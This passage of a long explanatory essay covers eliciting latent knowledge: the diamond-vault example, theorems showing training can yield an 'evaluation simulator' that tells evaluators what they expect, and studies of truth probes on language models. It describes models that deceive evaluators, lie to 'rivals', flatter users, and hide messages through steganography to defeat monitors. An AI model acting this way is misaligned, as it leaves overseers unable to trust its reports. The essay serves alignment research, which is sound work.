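In these 61 per cent of samples, the two reporters agree on every training case. The other 39 per cent each include at least one plan whose footage fools the evaluator into labelling it safe. The simulator matches her label and the translator doesn't, so the loss favours the simulator.

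A bigger sample doesn't help. With 50,000 plans, the chance of missing all the lying ones falls below 1 per cent, and on average five false labels count against the translator. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the procedure could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The rate in this example is exactly one in 10,000. They think careful labelling could achieve far lower rates, and they regard the case with no errors, where both reporters have the same loss, as the more basic difficulty.

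By most standards the simulator is an excellent reporter on random plans, where it errs 0.01 per cent of the time. If someone walked into the vault to check after each of 1,000 random test plans, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of finding no error.

But suppose the vault's planner carries out whichever plan the reporter gives the highest probability of keeping the diamond safe. Real protection tends to leave visible signs of risk, such as a robber who gets as far as the door, so a person might give the best genuine plan 99.9 per cent. A plan that puts a photograph of a quiet room in front of the camera shows no robbers, so a person might give it 99.99 per cent. The planner will then choose a deceptive plan every time, and the simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

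This result depends on the plans that only appear to protect the diamond looking better than the ones that do. Suppose instead that the reporter answers only yes or no, and the planner picks at random among the plans that get a yes. If only 900 of the million plans protect the diamond and another 100 appear to, the planner picks one of those 100 plans 10 per cent of the time, a thousand times as often as if it picked at random from all the plans. If nearly all the million plans protect the diamond, the rate stays close to 0.01 per cent. Choosing plans by the simulator's answers is therefore most dangerous when few plans work, which is also when people most need an AI to find one.

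A planner that relied on the direct translator would avoid all 100 lying plans, but only because we assumed a perfect predictor. Real predictors make mistakes, and a thorough search will tend to find plans whose dangers the predictor underestimates. The translator can't report a danger that the world model doesn't represent.

### Novelty and selection

The lying plans in this example belonged to the same million cases from which the trainers drew their sample, and their footage looked like that of any quiet night. An alarm triggered by footage unlike the training footage would therefore have missed them. The planner only made them more frequent, from one in 10,000 to every case that mattered.

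Conversely, a case can be new without misleading anyone. After the owner installs a new kind of lock, the camera still shows what is in the room, and the human simulator will probably still be right about the diamond. A case's novelty depends on how it compares with the training examples, which is separate from how it was selected.

Christiano and colleagues give a reason why selection is the greater danger. They list ways footage of people could look normal when things are not, including moving pictures, lifelike automata and actors paid to seem happy. Each breaks the usual causal chain from events to the camera. A broken chain could produce almost any picture, and it produces a normal one only if someone has worked to make it look normal. A camera that fails by accident is likely to show a blank screen, which nobody would mistake for normal footage.

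The vault's search can select a plan with hidden tampering without anyone intending to deceive, because it discards plans whose tampering shows. The physicist who applied the Wiedemann-Franz law to vanadium dioxide didn't have this problem, because nobody had chosen the material to make the formula look right. In an ordinary new case, the probability q that the sustaining condition still holds may be uncertain. In the vault, q is 99.99 per cent for random plans, but it can be zero for the plan the planner picks.

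### Honest answers and true answers

If bad labels were the only problem, the trainers could solve it by checking the training cases more carefully. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine what perfect feedback could achieve. They use causal influence diagrams, networks in which arrows run from causes to effects and some variables are an agent's decisions or rewards. A variable is latent for someone who can't observe it directly, as the diamond's position is for the evaluators, who see only footage. Latent variables may matter even if the AI has no better sensors than its user. For example, a drone and its operator might receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can interpret them.

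They distinguish true answers from honest ones. Suppose a question asks for the value of a variable Y, and the agent answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if the agent's own model, given what the agent observes, makes no other value more probable:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

Probabilities with the subscript A come from the agent's model, not the actual environment. Under this definition, the answer to a question is the agent's best guess, not its degree of confidence.

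Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, and he repeats a call that happens to be wrong. His answer is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct report. His answer is also honest but false. In both cases the referee's model of the situation doesn't match the world, and the direct translator can be honest but wrong in the same way.

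For very capable agents the distinction may not matter. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations determine the answer, and it performs well enough whenever its environment changes, then its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof relies on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that such an agent must have learned a nearly correct causal model. When the observations determine the answer, the correct model gives the true value a probability of 1, and the agent's probability approaches 1 as its performance improves. Once that probability exceeds one half, the true value is the agent's best guess. Rewarding true answers would therefore also reward honesty in these agents, provided someone could check which answers are true.

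### What perfect feedback cannot rule out

Friedl and colleagues include the evaluator that checks the agent's answers in the diagram. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always answers with what the evaluator believes is an evaluation simulator. This generalises the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be an automatic test or another AI.

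Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can predict. In the photograph case, the agent might be 99 per cent sure that the diamond has gone, and 98 per cent sure that the evaluator will judge it safe. It can then expect a reward of 0.98 for answering "safe" and 0.02 for answering "gone", so an agent that maximises its reward will say "safe" even though it believes the diamond has gone. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Random slips are not learnable in this sense. If the evaluator presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, the honest answer still earns 0.95 on average.

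Their theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in training is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The proof needs only one such mistake, because a single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest by their definition. The theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do outside the training cases. To get the highest possible reward over all million plans, an agent must call all 100 lying plans safe. The direct translator would therefore earn less than the simulator unless the training sample happened to contain no lying plans.

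Next they suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The argument then runs as follows.

1. In every training case, the evaluator's verdict is the best guess that anyone could make from the agent's observations.
2. The goal of giving the most probable answer and the goal of matching the evaluator therefore call for the same behaviour throughout training.
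3. In some case outside training, the evaluator is wrong in a way the agent can predict, and the two goals call for different answers.
4. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator is therefore optimal in training and dishonest in that case.
5. If the training strategy may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce this one.

Their example is an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly, so the examples fit equally well with an AI that learned to judge correctness and one that learned to predict the engineer. If the AI is later given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first kind may find the fault, while the second will say the code is correct.

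### What the theorems assume

The theorem about perfect feedback shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it will or probably will. It applies to strategies that are indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, for all the developers know, the training may produce either one. Given that assumption, most of the proof consists of showing that the simulator is among the agents that are optimal in training, and the conclusion then follows quickly.

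Their abstract states the result more broadly, as a limit on any training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour. But such a strategy may still favour some rules over others, perhaps because they are simpler or easier to reach by small adjustments. If developers knew that their procedure favoured the direct translator, the theorem wouldn't apply, because it assumes no such preference. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a procedure with that preference. The theorem shows that without one, correct answers on the training cases can't guarantee honesty.

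Other assumptions make the training easier than it would be in practice, which strengthens the negative result. The agent is never mistaken about what it observes, each question is unambiguously about the value of one variable, and the evaluator has a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call that last assumption overly optimistic. A real evaluator has mistaken beliefs as well as limited evidence, so an AI has more errors to learn.

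The theorem about learnable mistakes has narrower conditions. It covers almost all environments in which the best behaviour depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects only its reward. The vault meets the second condition while evaluators are labelling a fixed set of plans. Once the planner acts on the reporter's answers, those answers affect what happens to the diamond, and the proof no longer covers the whole system.

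The most important assumption for bridge principles is that the agent's model and the real environment contain the same variables. This assumes away ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues suggest that without this assumption we may have trouble even defining the problem, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

When the agent already has a variable for exactly what the question is about, the identity that Sklar and Causey would ask for is in place from the start. The evaluation simulator is still possible, because it may have a perfectly accurate variable for the diamond's position and use it only to work out what the evaluator will see.

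## What tests on language models show

Researchers can record the numbers inside a language model as it runs and fit a simple reporter to them. The reporter is a probe, a small classifier that uses those numbers to judge one property, such as whether a statement is true. Unlike the vault's owner, the researchers know the right answers in the unfamiliar cases, so they can check whether the fitted bridge still holds there.

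### How a truth probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

To fit a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each one through the model and record the activations h at one layer, often at the last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. Then they look for a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a constant b, such that the formula

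p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

gives a number near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here w·h means that we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. Statisticians call this method logistic regression. It leaves the language model itself unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers often call a truth direction, and p rises as the activations move along it.

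The rule "a statement is true if p is above one half" is a bridge principle that ties the word "true" to a sum of activations. As with the vault's reporter, the main evidence for the rule is that it fits the examples.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that guesses gets about 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0 scores every false statement above every true one, which would be very unlikely if the activations contained nothing related to truth.

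### Earlier tests

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues made 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition questions, Bob's mistake was to add one to the first digit of the result, so 21 + 34 = 65 counted as true. They fitted probes on Alice's questions only and scored them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually kept following the correct answer. On a scale where 0 is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers and 100 is that of a probe fitted to the right answers in Alice's prompts, the best method scored 89, or 75 when Bob's questions were also harder than the fitting examples. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues pointed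 out that the fitting examples couldn't determine whether a probe would follow the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same on Alice's questions.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a small software version of SmartVault. Each case is a short program that puts a diamond in a list, lets a "robber" and a "protector" make changes, and then takes three measurements of the list's contents: the greatest shine, the greatest hardness and a printed description. In one case the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code alters the vault so that the other two measurements also look right. A detector is allowed to learn from trusted cases without tampering, and its score is the chance that it rates a real success above a fake one.

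Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the techniques came close to a classifier trained on the true labels. In another of their four datasets, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. Probes refitted on the trusted stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones, scoring well below 0.5. On a dataset of computer functions that pass their tests but may be wrong, no technique came close to the classifier trained on true labels.

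Later experiments trained models to hold specific knowledge and then tried to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. The same group's second paper that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The most effective methods in that paper wrote the opening of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an additional persona inside the model to report what the model represents, rather than fitting a probe from outside.

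### Three failures that look alike

A probe can work on the examples used to fit it and fail on new ones for at least three reasons. A low score on the new examples isn't enough to tell these reasons apart, but a second probe can help.

| Failure | What happened | What a second probe would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong property | Two properties had the same labels in every fitting example, and the probe followed the unwanted one | A probe fitted where the properties differ works on the same activations |
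| Narrow fit | The fitting examples were too much alike, and the probe relied on features peculiar to them | A probe fitted on more varied examples works on the same activations |
| Changed representation | The activations no longer separate true from false statements in the new cases | Even a probe fitted on the new cases does badly |

If the reporter has learned the wrong property or been fitted to too narrow a set of examples, the world model may be accurate and the reporter is at fault. If the representation has changed, the problem is in the world model, and even a direct translator would go wrong. The first two causes aren't sharply distinct, since more varied examples fix both, but the AUROC can help tell them apart. It falls towards 0 if the unwanted property is the opposite of truth in the new cases, and is near 0.5 if the reporter relies on features unrelated to truth there.

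The four studies below used open models, none of them a current frontier model, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### When the true answer and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game that deliberately produces the wrong-property failure. In each round, a prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A speaker then claims to be the model's ally or its rival, asks for the bit, and sets a code for the answer, such as K for 1 and L for 0. The code changes from round to round, and the model replies with a single letter. The rules require a true answer to an ally and a false answer to a rival.

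Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on a game in which a true answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1 point. A false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a true one lost 2. Three separate training runs each produced a model that answered falsely in every rival round of the evaluation.

In ally rounds, the secret bit always matches the prescribed answer, so the labels cannot distinguish the two. A truth probe fitted on these rounds is therefore also a probe for the prescribed answer. Every label is correct, but more ally rounds would not separate the two, much as Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback would suggest.

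The probe fitted on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit when applied to the model's last layer in rival rounds. But a probe that Jayabahu fitted on a mixture of ally and rival rounds, labelled with the true bit, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three models. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

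The ally probe's score also has an exact counterpart. For any single set of scores on the rival rounds:

1. The AUROC for the secret bit is the share of pairs, each made up of one round with bit 1 and one with bit 0, in which the bit-1 round scores higher. A tie counts as half.
2. In rival rounds the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so in every pair the two rounds swap roles.
3. A pair that counts for the bit therefore counts against the prescribed answer, and vice versa, so the two AUROCs add up to 1.

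The ally probe thus scored 0.994 as a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu checked the sum at 751 combinations of model and layer, and the error never exceeded about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a rounding error. This check only tests the software, because the sum follows from how the labels were defined. The sum does not force the ally probe to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the bit. In the models where the ally probe reversed, probes at earlier layers had read the bit perfectly, which fits what Mallen and colleagues saw in their quirky models.

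Reversing the ally probe's predictions would make it right about rivals but wrong about allies, so the mixed probe must work differently. Suppose its score were a weighted sum of only the prescribed answer and whether the speaker was a rival. The weight on the prescribed answer would have to be positive for allies, because their bit is 1 when the prescribed answer is 1, and negative for rivals, because their bit is 1 when the prescribed answer is 0. A single weight can't be both, so the mixed probe must use other information about the bit.

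Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may only be reading a copy that the model has carried forward. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result, and tested it with a version in which the model has to work the bit out. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and says that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter and 0 otherwise. A mixed probe on a Gemma model could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version it was no better than guessing up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 later, which suggests that the model computed the bit. However, this model had only been instructed to deceive, and in a repeat run it answered rivals falsely in only 54.5 per cent of rounds. Three attempts to train a model with rewards on this harder game did not produce one that reliably treated allies and rivals differently, so the most striking result so far exists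 only for stated bits.

The mixed probe used about 700 rounds and the ally probe about half as many. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so the gain may come partly from the additional data. The results for held-out ally rounds were not kept, so there is no direct test of the claim that one probe works for both kinds of speaker. All of these results come from a single author and a game with one-letter answers. Fitting a mixed probe also requires rival rounds with correct labels, which someone watching a model that has not yet been caught lying may not have.

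Still, Jayabahu argues that the result weakens a common inference, because a probe score below 0.5 doesn't by itself prove that a model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu cites two other 2026 studies in which deception probes scored below chance. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, reports an average of 0.376 in new domains after further training, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan and colleagues, reports 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. Jayabahu didn't repeat these studies and doesn't claim that aliasing explains their results.

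### Statements with "not" in them

Aliased labels can also arise without a game. Every statement of the form "The city of Paris is in France" is true exactly when the city and country match. A probe fitted on such statements might respond to truth, or only to whether the city and country match. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" distinguishes these possibilities, because it is true even though the city and country don't match.

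Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on plain statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on statements with "not". On plain statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. On statements with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs of about 0, so they called the true ones false and the false ones true. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. Testing the early probes only on plain statements would not have revealed the error.

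Matching names are one possible explanation of the reversal. Poulis and colleagues themselves describe it using two directions. One follows truth in every statement, and the other follows truth in plain statements but reverses in statements containing "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10 per cent. By layer 12 each accounts for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounts for the larger share.

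Jayabahu's case differs in that the truth was readable at the last layer of the reward-trained Gemma, but the ally probe missed it. In Llama's early layers, Poulis and colleagues conclude, the model has not yet computed the truth of the statement, so better-chosen examples would help little. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had already identified the two directions in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) and proposed that together they represent truth in language models. Poulis and colleagues observe that this analysis used layer 12, where the two directions happen to be about equally strong, and interpret the result as a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent arrangement.

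Researchers also varied how much work it takes to judge a statement. A probe fitted on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, while one fitted on the five-city claims scored 0.82. The activations therefore contain information that the first probe could not use, which suggests that its fit was too narrow. On statements involving three arithmetic operations, even a probe fitted on that task reached only 0.59 in one setting, so the model may have no usable representation of the answer. The harder statements in this design are also longer, so length could account for some of the decline.

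Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction for simple facts, making it almost perpendicular to the direction for the bare statement. But the question helped some probes transfer, and those fitted on two-step arithmetic reached an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts. Poulis and colleagues tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, read only the last token, and did not compare the probes with what the models would have answered.

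### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

If probes fail partly because their examples are too narrow, the remedy is to fit them on more kinds of statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried this with Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
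- logical
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, about conduct that people generally approve or disapprove of.

A probe fitted on any one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

They then tested two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with an invented biography in which the user claims, for instance, to have a doctorate in the subject and to believe the answer is (A). They counted it as a lie if the model changed its answer to agree. For expectation-inverted lying, they asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because a false statement then does what the user asked, they counted the true statements as lies. Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on both, barely better than guessing.

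On the expectation-inverted statements, a probe that measured literal truth perfectly would score near 0, because it would rank them almost exactly backwards, and one that measured compliance with the user would score near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes measured neither consistently. In the sycophancy results, some of the changed answers may not be lies. A model might treat a specialist's opinion as evidence and change its estimate, and a probe would then be right not to flag the new answer. Ying and colleagues take the model's first answer as its true belief, which is reasonable but hard to check.

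When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the kinds together, it did about as well on each as the best probe for that kind. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes fitted on one kind had missed it. Those probes show the narrow-fit failure, since the same activations supported a much better probe. But the joint probe had examples of both kinds of lie to learn from, so its score doesn't predict how it would do on a kind left out of its training. Ying and colleagues say that even a broadly trained probe may miss new types of deception.

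One successful set of weights does not prove that the model has a single concept of truth. A probe with 8,192 activations to weigh could add together several separate features, each useful for one kind of statement, as Ying and colleagues mention. The word "true" would then correspond to a collection of features that the probe combined to fit its data, which would be a correlation rather than an identity.

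They also found a measure that predicts how well a probe fitted on one dataset, A, will do on another, B. It is a version of the cosine between the two probes' weights:

c = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together on the test data. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The formula is also the ordinary correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same statements. If B's own probe is almost always right on B, then A's probe will do well to the extent that its scores agree with B's, and the close fit is less surprising. The measure also requires B's probe, which nobody can fit without labelled examples from B.

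Comparing base models with the chat models made from them by further training suggests that training can also alter the representation itself. Probes fitted on four of the kinds of truth (all except the ethical one) scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help to explain why chat models flatter their users more. The chat model's activations still separated sycophantic from sincere answers, but in a direction further from the one for ordinary truth. This result doesn't fit neatly into any one row of the table above, because the representation moved but was not lost.

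### Unfamiliar wording

A probe fitted on the new cases gives the clearest sign of a changed representation. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used such probes to study statements worded unlike the text that language models learn from. They altered statements from four question sets by adding typing errors and punctuation noise, using the word order of Yoda's speech, inserting negations, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each altered set, they fitted new probes and scored them on statements altered in the same way. Ten models from four families gave similar results.

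To measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model, they used its perplexity:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave each token before seeing it. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. For one family of models, whose training text is public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that perplexity closely tracks how rarely similar phrases occur in that text.

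On the simplest question set, all the methods tested separated true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as perplexity rose for linear probes, small neural networks that can pick up more complicated patterns, and a method that asks the model whether the statement is true. The fall was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Among the models tested, scores fell most sharply for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly at all for Gemma 3 4B.

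The sizes of these slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but one is −1.76. In a regression with a single predictor, standardising both variables makes the slope equal to their correlation, which cannot be below −1, so Haller and colleagues must have used some other scaling. The scaling doesn't affect the direction of the effect.

The choice of examples doesn't seem to be at fault in these cases, since the probes had labelled examples of the altered wording. The model's own answers also got worse, which suggests the same conclusion. Haller and colleagues admit that some of their alterations are unnatural, and that punctuation noise in particular is unlikely in ordinary use. Poulis and colleagues regard the two studies as complementary, since one corrupts the wording and the other makes the statement harder to judge.

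Negation was an exception. It neither raised perplexity nor lowered the more flexible probe's score. Haller and colleagues infer that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of the fitted probe, not the representation. The results of Poulis and colleagues for the middle layers support this, but Haller's own test is weaker evidence than it looks. If every statement in the altered set contains "not", a feature that records only whether the city and the country match would separate true from false as well as before, with its sign reversed. The newly fitted probe would learn the reversed sign and score just as highly. Ruling this out requires fitting the probe on plain and negated statements together, or fitting it on one kind and scoring it on the other.

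Fitting a new probe for each condition can also mislead in the opposite direction, as Jayabahu found with 15 versions of an instruction to Llama 3.1 8B. Fitting a new probe on ally rounds for each of 14 versions gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in rival rounds, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single fixed probe, fitted on the remaining version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so much of the apparent change came from the fitting. For one version, the new and fixed probes both classified every held-out ally round correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival rounds.

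Keeping one probe fixed does not solve the problem, though. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit to the game where the model works the bit out, one scored as low as 0.282, while new probes fitted on the second game reached 1.000. Haller and colleagues avoided the specific pitfall in Jayabahu's 14 versions because they fitted and scored each probe on the same kind of altered statement, with labels for both true and false ones.

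### Reading a fact and using it

A probe that correctly identifies true statements from a model's activations shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information to produce its answers. Researchers test this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction as the model runs and checking whether its answers change.

Ying and colleagues tested steering in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question they measured the ratio of the probability the model gave the correct answer to the probability it gave a wrong answer of the same type. Pushing the model along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while pushing it along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by about 5 per cent and fell by about 7 per cent, so both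 effects are small. The general direction may do worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the questions tested only facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

Jayabahu's steering results are similar. One Gemma model always lied to rivals, and steering it along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive, steering along the ally probe's direction changed the answers more than steering along the mixed probe's, although the ally probe was much worse at predicting the bit. Steering along the mixed probe's direction did change a Qwen model's answers, but only when the push was stronger than any tried on Gemma. Each push was also the same in every round, so it could have made the model favour one answer regardless of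 the bit.

The model that always answered rivals falsely must use the bit somewhere, because otherwise about half its answers to rivals would be true by chance. The failed pushes therefore show at most that the model doesn't use the feature the mixed probe detects, at the layers and strengths Jayabahu tried.

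## What would justify trusting a mapping on new cases

The vault's owner needs a reporter for plans that nobody can label correctly, so she can't check it against known answers, as the researchers who tested probes on language models could. She has to base her trust on something else, such as the choice of examples, the training procedure or what goes on inside the model.

### Examples that separate rival properties

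Trainers who suspect that two properties have the same labels throughout the training data can add cases in which the labels differ, as Jayabahu did with the mixed probe. A single case can be enough. Someone who has thought of the photograph trick can remove the diamond, hang a photograph of it in front of the camera and label the case "gone". A reporter that reports what a viewer would conclude then no longer fits the data.

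This method rules out only the rivals that somebody has thought of. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found such a rival in an existing test. Their detector was meant to flag when a quirky model switches from correct answers to Bob's mistakes. In the original questions every normal prompt named Alice, so a detector could succeed just by detecting a different name. They introduced 16 names for correct answers and 16 for mistakes, and tested the detector on names that were new to it. On every set of questions except modular addition the detector did no better than before, and on many it did much worse.

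Trainers could use a wide variety of examples instead, hoping that an unwanted property will not fit them all. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests this with 29 datasets. It trains probes on 28 of them to detect the intent behind a prompt, then scores the probes on the one left out. It concludes that the probes learn a mixture of intent and surface features of the datasets. More flexible probes did better on average, but not on every dataset.

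Some properties may also be impossible to learn from any feasible number of examples. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose bad behaviour is set off by a trigger resembling a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without the key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a very flexible probe does no better than guessing on new inputs, however well it fits the old ones. This worst-case theorem does not imply that ordinary models have such triggers, and according to the paper, flexible probes may work when the trigger is simpler.

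Simulations would give correct labels for deceptive cases, because the programmers know where the simulated diamond is. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that some entrants in a 2022 contest proposed this. The Center replied that building enough realistic simulations may be prohibitively difficult, and that a reporter could translate directly in the simulations but behave differently in the real world. The simulated examples may not distinguish such a reporter from one that translates directly everywhere.

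### Penalties that favour the translator

Most entries in the contest tried to change the training procedure rather than the examples. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. A typical proposal adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = mismatch with human answers + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If several reporters match the human answers equally well, the penalty decides between them. To justify trust, it has to be lower for the direct translator than for every reporter that fits the answers dishonestly, including ones nobody would think of building.

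One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary. When two plans lead to the same footage but only one keeps the diamond safe, the direct translator gives a different answer for each plan while the human simulator gives the same answer for both, so rewarding variety seems to favour the translator.

A dishonest reporter can earn the reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the histories that a human would consider possible, then answering as if that history were true. If a human would put the chance of a hidden theft at one in 10,000, this reporter announces a hidden theft for about one in 10,000 such plans, and is no more likely to do so when the diamond has been stolen.

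Another proposal is to give the reporter's answers to a separate AI, train that AI on a task such as guessing the predictor's activations, and reward the reporter if the answers help. Arbitrary answers are then much less useful, at least to an AI with limited computing power. But a reporter can hide information in its wording, a practice called steganography. If it can choose between four ways of saying "yes", each "yes" can carry two bits of information unrelated to the diamond.

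Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The Center replied that a reporter could still encode a message by choosing which possible world to describe. Footage leaves many details open, especially if tampering is possible, and the reporter could fill these in to suit its code. The Center regarded this as an additional pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that only this harder counterexample defeated.

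Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a system with a similar design. They trained one language model to turn an activation into a description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the descriptions read plausibly and grew more informative during training. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, so the Center's objection about hidden messages applies in principle.

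Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. Little changes in the world between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe".

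This works only if small changes in the predictor's state correspond to small changes in the world. A predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the text but reverses the meaning. The direct translator would then have to make abrupt changes, so the simulator could get the lower penalty.

The counterexamples describe systems that could exist, but nobody has shown that training usually produces them, so a penalty might still make an honest reporter more likely. But the owner would need evidence that the penalty had worked in her system, and a low penalty doesn't provide it, because the dishonest reporters in the counterexamples have low penalties too.

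### Learning without labels for the hard cases

Two kinds of methods don't require people to label hard cases. Unsupervised elicitation looks for a pattern in unlabelled examples that behaves like truth. Easy-to-hard generalisation fits a reporter on labelled easy cases and applies it to hard ones, as the first vault proposal did.

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an unsupervised method. It runs each question through a model twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and fits a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. It looks for the weights that minimise

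(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

on average over the questions. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both versions a probability of one half. A probe that always follows the truth gets a perfect score of zero, because exactly one version is true. But so does a probe that follows the opinion of a character in the prompt, because the character also accepts exactly one version. The formula cannot tell truth from any other property that belongs to one version and not the other.

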